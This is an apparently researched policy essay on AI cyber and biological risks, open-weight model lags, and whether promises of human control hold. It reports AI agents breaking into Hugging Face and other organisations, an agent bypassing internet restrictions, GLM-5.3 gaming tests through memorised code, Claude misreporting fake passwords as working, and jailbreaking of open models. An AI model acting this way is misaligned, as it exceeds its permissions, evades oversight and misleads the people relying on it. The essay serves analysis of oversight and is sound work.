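Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports a weaker performance in tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, which was still the company's best result for an open model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and its memory of that code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on memorised code. A score on familiar code may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would perform on a hospital's own software, which no model has seen before.

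### What a few months' lag means

One way to compare models is by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, a model L months behind the leader can do tasks that are

2^(−L/d)

times as long as the leader's. Suppose the doubling time is four months, which is close to recent estimates for software work. An open model four months behind can then do tasks half as long.

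| Estimate | Basis | Lag | Task length compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many kinds of benchmark | 4 months | 50% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | 42–50% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months | About 30% |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | 30–35% |
| NCSC, December 2026 | AISI's cyber results | 4 to 6 months | 35–50% |

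An open model may be able to carry out an attack even if it can only do tasks half as long as the leading model can. If task length doubles every four months and the leading model can do 16-hour tasks, an open model four months behind can do eight-hour tasks. It can therefore already break into a hospital's network if that would take a skilled person eight hours. Faster progress wouldn't help the hospital either. If task length doubled every two months, the open model could only do tasks a quarter as long as the leading model can, but it would still reach the leading model's current level in four months.

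Not everyone can run the best open model as soon as it comes out, because the largest ones need several expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A lone user with a gaming computer might therefore be 12 months behind, with a model that can handle tasks about an eighth as long as the leader's, but an extortionist can rent better hardware. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

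People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, or get past its safeguards, for hacking tasks. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

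That seems right for abilities the open models already have, but delaying the next abilities by several months could still be useful. A lag of two or three years would greatly strengthen the case for denial, because even slow hospitals could install most patches in that time.

### Stealing and copying

These lags don't apply to someone who steals a closed model's weights, because the thief gets the leader's own model. RAND, a research institute, listed 38 ways to attempt this in a 2024 report on securing model weights, and thought keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment. A thief also needs servers to run the model. A large state could get them easily, but a small gang would be limited in how many copies it could use at once.

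Model weights have leaked without sophisticated theft. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither was the best model of its day, but both cases show how easily weights shared with a limited group can become available to anyone.

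A rival can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved as a result.

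Distillation probably works less well for the most dangerous skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The model beat GLM-5.2 at building exploits but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This would make sense, because a distilled model can learn only from the answers the original model gives, and closed models often refuse to write exploits.

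If so, a company could slow copiers by refusing dangerous requests or by keeping its best model off general sale. Both measures would also make the model less useful to defenders, and they wouldn't stop a well-funded rival from developing the same skills through its own training, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3.

### When the human in the loop is the attacker

The best-known case of AI-driven spying involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

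By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. It mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting the network to attacking it and to make the final decision about which data to take.

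This is a human in the loop in the same sense as the technician who approves patches, but here the approval step helped the spies.

The spies also seem to have needed people to check the AI's work, because Claude sometimes claimed to have working passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, as many as four according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Attackers will have less reason to check as models become more reliable, and Amdahl's law also limits their speed. If people do 10 to 20 percent of the work, a campaign can be at most five to ten times as fast as one done entirely by hand, however fast the AI is. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous attack systems against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August 2026.

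Outside security researchers were sceptical of parts of Anthropic's account. It didn't include the technical traces that other defenders would need to check it or to look for the same group on their own networks. Critics also asked what Anthropic was counting when it said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, since hackers have automated much of what they do with ordinary scripts for years, and this group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic also stood to benefit from an account in which its model was powerful and its staff caught the spies.

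These are good reasons to doubt how new the campaign was or how much Claude contributed, but weaker reasons to doubt that a state-backed group used a commercial model to attack real organisations. The spies did not need to steal or build a model because they could use one that was on sale, which complicates the choice between denial and defence. But because the model was closed, Anthropic could ban their accounts once it noticed them. Nobody could have cut them off if they had been running GLM-5.3 on their own servers.

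### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks test what the models can do without a skilled spy in charge. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's hardest short tasks the two scored about the same, at 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, so persuading one to hold back would have delayed the capability very little.

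The networks in AISI's test had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. Many hospitals probably have weak security.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with no planted route for attackers. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through. On December 1 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had got through in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while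 GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Automatic protection software was running, but no human or AI team responded to alarms. The NCSC said the result didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. It did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

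The test's lack of a security team is its most important limitation for anyone choosing between denial and defence. The median attack took 15 hours, which leaves plenty of time for a person to approve a response if she or her software detects the intruder. AISI could run the same test with a defending agent as capable as the attacker, and vary how long a person takes to approve the defender's actions. If the defender usually won even with a person approving its actions, the case for relying on defence would be much stronger. If it won only when it could act alone, hospitals could be safe but would have to give up some human control. If it usually lost either way, governments would have a good reason to restrict such models for as long as they could.

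The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Some attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from an autonomous intruder to a better-written email, so these attacks are clearer evidence of intent than of capability.

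### What defenders have gained

Defenders have used the same models to fix many faults. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders across Project Glasswing, the early-access programme through which Mozilla got access, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

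Some of the vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview would have been found without a better model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. According to Anthropic, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), at Epoch AI, think Mythos Preview's advance in building exploits was real and large. They are less sure how much better it is at finding vulnerabilities, because the companies in Project Glasswing also spent much more on the search.

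Fixing a fault helps a defender most if an attacker would have found the same one. Suppose a program has 500 faults and one thorough search finds 80 percent of them. The defenders fix those 400, leaving 100. If the attacker's model has the same strengths and blind spots, it finds nothing new. If it is equally thorough but its chance of finding each fault is independent of the defenders', it finds about 80 of the 100, and the attacker may need only one. If the defenders ran four independent searches, about one fault would be left, as long as nobody added new ones. Defence therefore looks much better for a browser whose maker searches constantly than for an old pump that somebody checked once.

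Fixing a fault can also show attackers where it was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed code offers only limited protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

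While only defenders have a model that can write exploits, people have some time to install a patch after it is published. Once attackers have a similar model, they can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. A hospital that needs a year to install the patch may then be vulnerable for most of that year, and the lag between open and closed models no longer protects it. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. A browser with automatic updates might manage that, but the hospital can't unless programmes like ARPA-H's make patching medical devices much faster.

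In October 2026, critical flaws were disclosed so quickly that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says this was when the cyber risks of AI started to become real, and notes a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert sees that strain partly as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to fix things. The number of newly disclosed flaws can't settle whether he is right, because it rises whether defenders or attackers find them. Better evidence would be how long organisations take to install a fix after a flaw is disclosed, and how many are broken into during that time.

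Open models can also help the people under attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

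Developers of open models can also give defenders a little time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but it makes almost no difference to equipment that takes a year to patch. Evidence from 2026 suggests that well-staffed software makers can benefit greatly from these models, while organisations that patch slowly are in more danger than before. Faster patching and a longer delay would both help those organisations, but neither would be enough alone.

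### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Many people consider biological weapons a stronger argument for denial, because the human body cannot be patched in an afternoon the way software can. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

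Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). AI therefore gave no measurable advantage in finishing the sequence. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been chance.

This study is reassuring about the models of the time because it tested what people could do at a laboratory bench. Exam-style tests had been more alarming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Apparently a model can give excellent advice that a beginner still can't follow, perhaps because the beginner lacks practical skill or doesn't know what to ask.

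The trial doesn't show that current models are equally harmless. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and by December 2026 developers had been improving them for almost a year and a half. We can't use the software task lengths in the table above to estimate how much more the newer models would help, because laboratory work takes practice and can't go faster than cells grow. The trial also tested only beginners. Good advice could make more difference to a trained biologist, who might need help with only one difficult step.

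Active Site's trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would probably have detected the increase less than a third of the time. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

A trial of that size with current models could strengthen or weaken the case for restricting them. If beginners with AI did no better than those without it, governments would have less reason to restrict models over biological risks, and screening DNA orders might be enough for now. If AI doubled or tripled their success rate, the case for keeping such models closed would be much stronger, because an open model would give the same help to people whom no company could monitor or ban. Researchers would have to run the trial quickly, because the 2025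 trial lasted about eight weeks and an open model may match a closed one within four to seven months.

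## Whether promises of human control hold among rivals

If rivals can match a leading model within months, human control depends partly on whether those rivals promise to maintain it and mean what they promise. Governments and companies have made such promises about weapons, nuclear launches and the training of new models. Outsiders can check very few of these promises, and most have come under pressure from a war, a customer or a competitor.

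### The word "appropriate"

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. American officials have explained at the UN that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets may satisfy the rule if she understands the weapon and has good reason to use it there.

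The directive also requires testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. Automatic guns that defend a crewed ship under human supervision, such as the Phalanx, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons in an emergency. The directive binds only the department that wrote it, and the department can change it but has to tell Congress.

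Other countries would struggle to check whether the department follows its own rule, because the wreckage from an attack doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't reveal how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

### Drones that lose their link

In the war in Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a strong reason to rely less on drone pilots. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio while watching through its camera, and jamming often cuts the link as the drone gets close to its target. Engineers have therefore added software that takes over for the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on her screen, and the drone steers itself into it even if she loses the video.

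In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of the five to ten it needs when steering by hand. An army fighting for survival is unlikely to give up that advantage while its enemy keeps it.

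A person still picks the target, so the software removes less human control than it may seem to. But she can no longer call off the attack in the last few seconds, for example if a child walks up to the vehicle. If software picked the target too, no person would approve the attack.

Jamming doesn't make that next step inevitable, because engineers can sometimes protect the pilot's link to the drone instead of replacing the pilot. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so the pilot stays in control until the end. The cable can snag, and it limits how far the drone can fly.

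Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept an international treaty on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's use of the software is consistent with that position, because a treaty could bind Russia too.

### Two more years of talks

Countries have discussed such a treaty for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's objections over procedure also forced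 several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The countries agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves a binding treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the conference had missed an opportunity, pointing out that a month earlier, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations.

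The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, at least one would object about 72 percent of the time. In this case the objectors included some of the countries with the most advanced weapons, which makes agreement harder.

Willing countries could write a treaty of their own, as they did for landmines in 1997. That would get around the veto but leave out the countries whose weapons matter most. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Five of the six NATO countries that border Russia withdrew from the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

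### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Rivals have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting included a similar point. The statement is a political promise, and it doesn't cover Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

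Nobody has reported a violation, but this is weak evidence that the promise has held, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its launch systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. An AI system that sorted warnings of an attack could leave a president with a few minutes and one recommended response. The president would still make the decision but might have no more real influence than a technician who approves every patch.

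Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so they can't use the same words for very different levels of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only people be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

Leaders have good reason to keep this promise even without inspections, because a leader who lets a machine decide on a launch gives up his own power over the most important order he could give. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but it is generally thought to have left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. A government that feared losing its crew as well might automate that step.

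Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese account of their meeting added that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that these arrangements include no way to verify or enforce compliance. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which can reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

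For the channel to work, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into another country's websites might qualify.

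After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Taken literally, it would forbid the automatic guns on both countries' warships, so it presumably means something narrower. The agreement is far broader than the 2024 statement but also much vaguer.

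### The Pentagon changes supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested a seller's promise. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

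In February, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but said that current AI wasn't reliable enough to power them. This was a promise to keep people involved only until the technology improved. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

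The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't decide how the military operates. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the change a "simple, commonsense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering critical operations, according to Common Dreams. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and commanders need to know in advance what their software will do. But if the only limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, much may depend on the judgement of whoever runs the Pentagon.

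On February 24, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

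OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Within nine weeks, by May 1, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Claude had at first been the only AI model available on those networks, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep the Pentagon from getting advanced AI on broader terms.

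But the Pentagon couldn't switch immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March *Washington Post* report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) states that Anthropic had offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost during the transition. A supplier may have some bargaining power while its product is hard to replace, but Anthropic chose not to use that power, which would have meant cutting off a military at war.

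In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a bad motive and the second, in the majority's view, doesn't. The majority thought it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, although Amodei had said the company never objected to particular operations.

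The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

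Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with many other customers could afford to keep its promise, but a small defence supplier might have gone bankrupt.

### What the replacement agreed to

OpenAI, too, says it has a red line against directing autonomous weapons. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that its contract prohibits this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not human approval of each attack, so this clause may prohibit very little.

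OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws and policies of the time, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit later by changing its policy. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears to be wrong under American contract law. The published wording gives a date for Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing, not in the sentence about human control.

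OpenAI's technical safeguards could matter more than the wording. Its models run only in the cloud, with its own filters, and staff with security clearances help oversee them. Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI may therefore be better able to notice a violation, provided its staff can see enough of the classified work. To act on one, the company would also have to be willing to cut off a very large customer.

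OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which its contract doesn't allow. That is reasonable for steering a drone that has lost its link. But a model in the cloud could pick targets from satellite pictures and send them to drones running much simpler software. It is unclear from the contract as published whether this would count as directing an autonomous weapon, and the answer would again depend largely on the Pentagon's policy.

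### A European law with a later start

A law can avoid some of these problems by binding every supplier in a market. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

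But Article 14 usually doesn't require anyone to approve actions in advance, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The patching agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though an AI system that set doses on the hospital's infusion pumps probably would.

The law also applies to foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU, and to some whose systems are used elsewhere but produce results for use in the EU. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Foreign companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply. The rules don't cover systems used only for military purposes or national security, so they wouldn't have affected the Pentagon's choice.

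Regulators can ask for documents and logs, but providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. An inspector could test whether a stop button works, but would find it harder to tell whether the person monitoring the system would notice a problem and press the button in time.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay said the technical standards weren't ready, which was true, but many also worried that the rules would hold back European companies. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay to December 2027. We therefore can't yet learn from Article 14 whether companies would keep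 people in control under a binding law.

### Pledges to pause

AI companies have also promised to pause development if they can't make their models safe. Anthropic made such a pledge in 2023 but dropped it in a policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the same day, and within a week of weakening this pledge the company had kept another safety promise at great expense.

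The new condition applies the non-adoption argument to pausing. If a rival is only weeks behind, a company that pauses may achieve little except losing its lead. But leading companies are often that close together, so the condition could excuse a company from pausing in most cases where a pause might be needed.

Companies did pause later that year, after their agents had caused trouble. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

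OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered other training and tool use with the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1, so the pause apparently didn't delay development for long.

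A short pause sets a company back much less than a long one. Suppose the length of tasks that a company's models can do doubles every four months. A complete two-week pause would leave its models limited to tasks about 8 percent shorter than if it had carried on, and a six-month pause to tasks about 65 percent shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic paused only part of their work, so they probably lost less than this. Their pauses show that companies will stop for a few weeks after a frightening accident, but not that they would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

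In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries, to make it easier to slow down together. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Neither company could coordinate the whole industry without the others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

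Trump opposed rules that would hold AI back. Instead, on September 29, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page voluntary accord, which he described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee these steps. The companies also promised to prevent their models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.

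The accord doesn't require a pause or human approval of what a model does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. Companies could so choose lenient auditors. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models haven't signed the accord.

In December, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their boards would aim to review compliance by the same date. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. Published audit results would be much more useful, especially if an auditor found a serious problem and the company delayed a profitable model because of it.

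### When rivals keep a promise

A simple model helps to explain why some of these promises last longer than others. Suppose several rivals have promised to keep a person in control, and one of them could gain g by secretly breaking the promise for a year. The others notice with probability q. If they do, they drop human control too, and the first rival loses L in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the one before, it does better by keeping the promise when

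g < q × L × δ / (1 − δ)

Suppose δ is 0.9, so δ/(1 − δ) equals 9. If rivals have a 50 percent chance of noticing a broken promise, the promise holds as long as the gain from breaking it is less than 4.5 times the yearly loss. If they have only a 2 percent chance, the gain must be less than 0.18 times the yearly loss. A government that might lose a war this year cares less about later years. If its δ is 0.5, then even with a 50 percent chance of detection, the promise holds only if the gain is less than half the yearly loss.

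The real cases also differ in who has to agree and in how easily a customer can go elsewhere.

| Case | Who has to agree | Can others see a violation? | Is there a shared fear? | Can someone else supply it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance in Ukraine | Two armies at war | Rarely | Weak compared with the fear of losing | Yes, many makers | More autonomy |
| A UN treaty on autonomous weapons | 128 states, by consensus | Rarely | Only partly | Yes, many makers | No binding rule |
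| The Biden–Xi statement | Two governments | Hardly at all | Yes, an accidental nuclear war | Not relevant | No known violation |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | One supplier and one buyer | Not directly by Anthropic | No, they disagreed about the risk | Yes, within weeks | The supplier kept its promise and the buyer left |
| Company pauses in 2026 | Each company alone | Only partly | Yes, after similar accidents | Yes, but a few weeks cost little | Short pauses |

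A handful of cases can't prove which feature matters most, and the European law and the White House accord are too new to add much evidence. But having only a few parties clearly isn't enough, since two armies, or a supplier and a buyer, can disagree as completely as 128 countries. A small group mainly makes agreement easier when its members already want similar things.

Shared fear seems to matter more. Biden and Xi could make their promise without inspections because both countries had a great deal to lose from an accidental nuclear war (a very large L in the model) and little to gain by letting a machine decide (a small g). The AI companies paused after seeing what their own agents could do. The Pentagon and Anthropic, by contrast, feared different things. Anthropic worried that an unreliable weapon would kill the wrong people, and the Pentagon worried that its software would refuse an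 order in battle.

Promises of human control also hold better when violations are visible, though the evidence for this is thinner. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, which made it difficult to keep the problem private. By contrast, if a drone chooses its own target, people outside the army may have no way to tell. Outsiders can check limits on chips more easily, but such limits don't keep a person in control.

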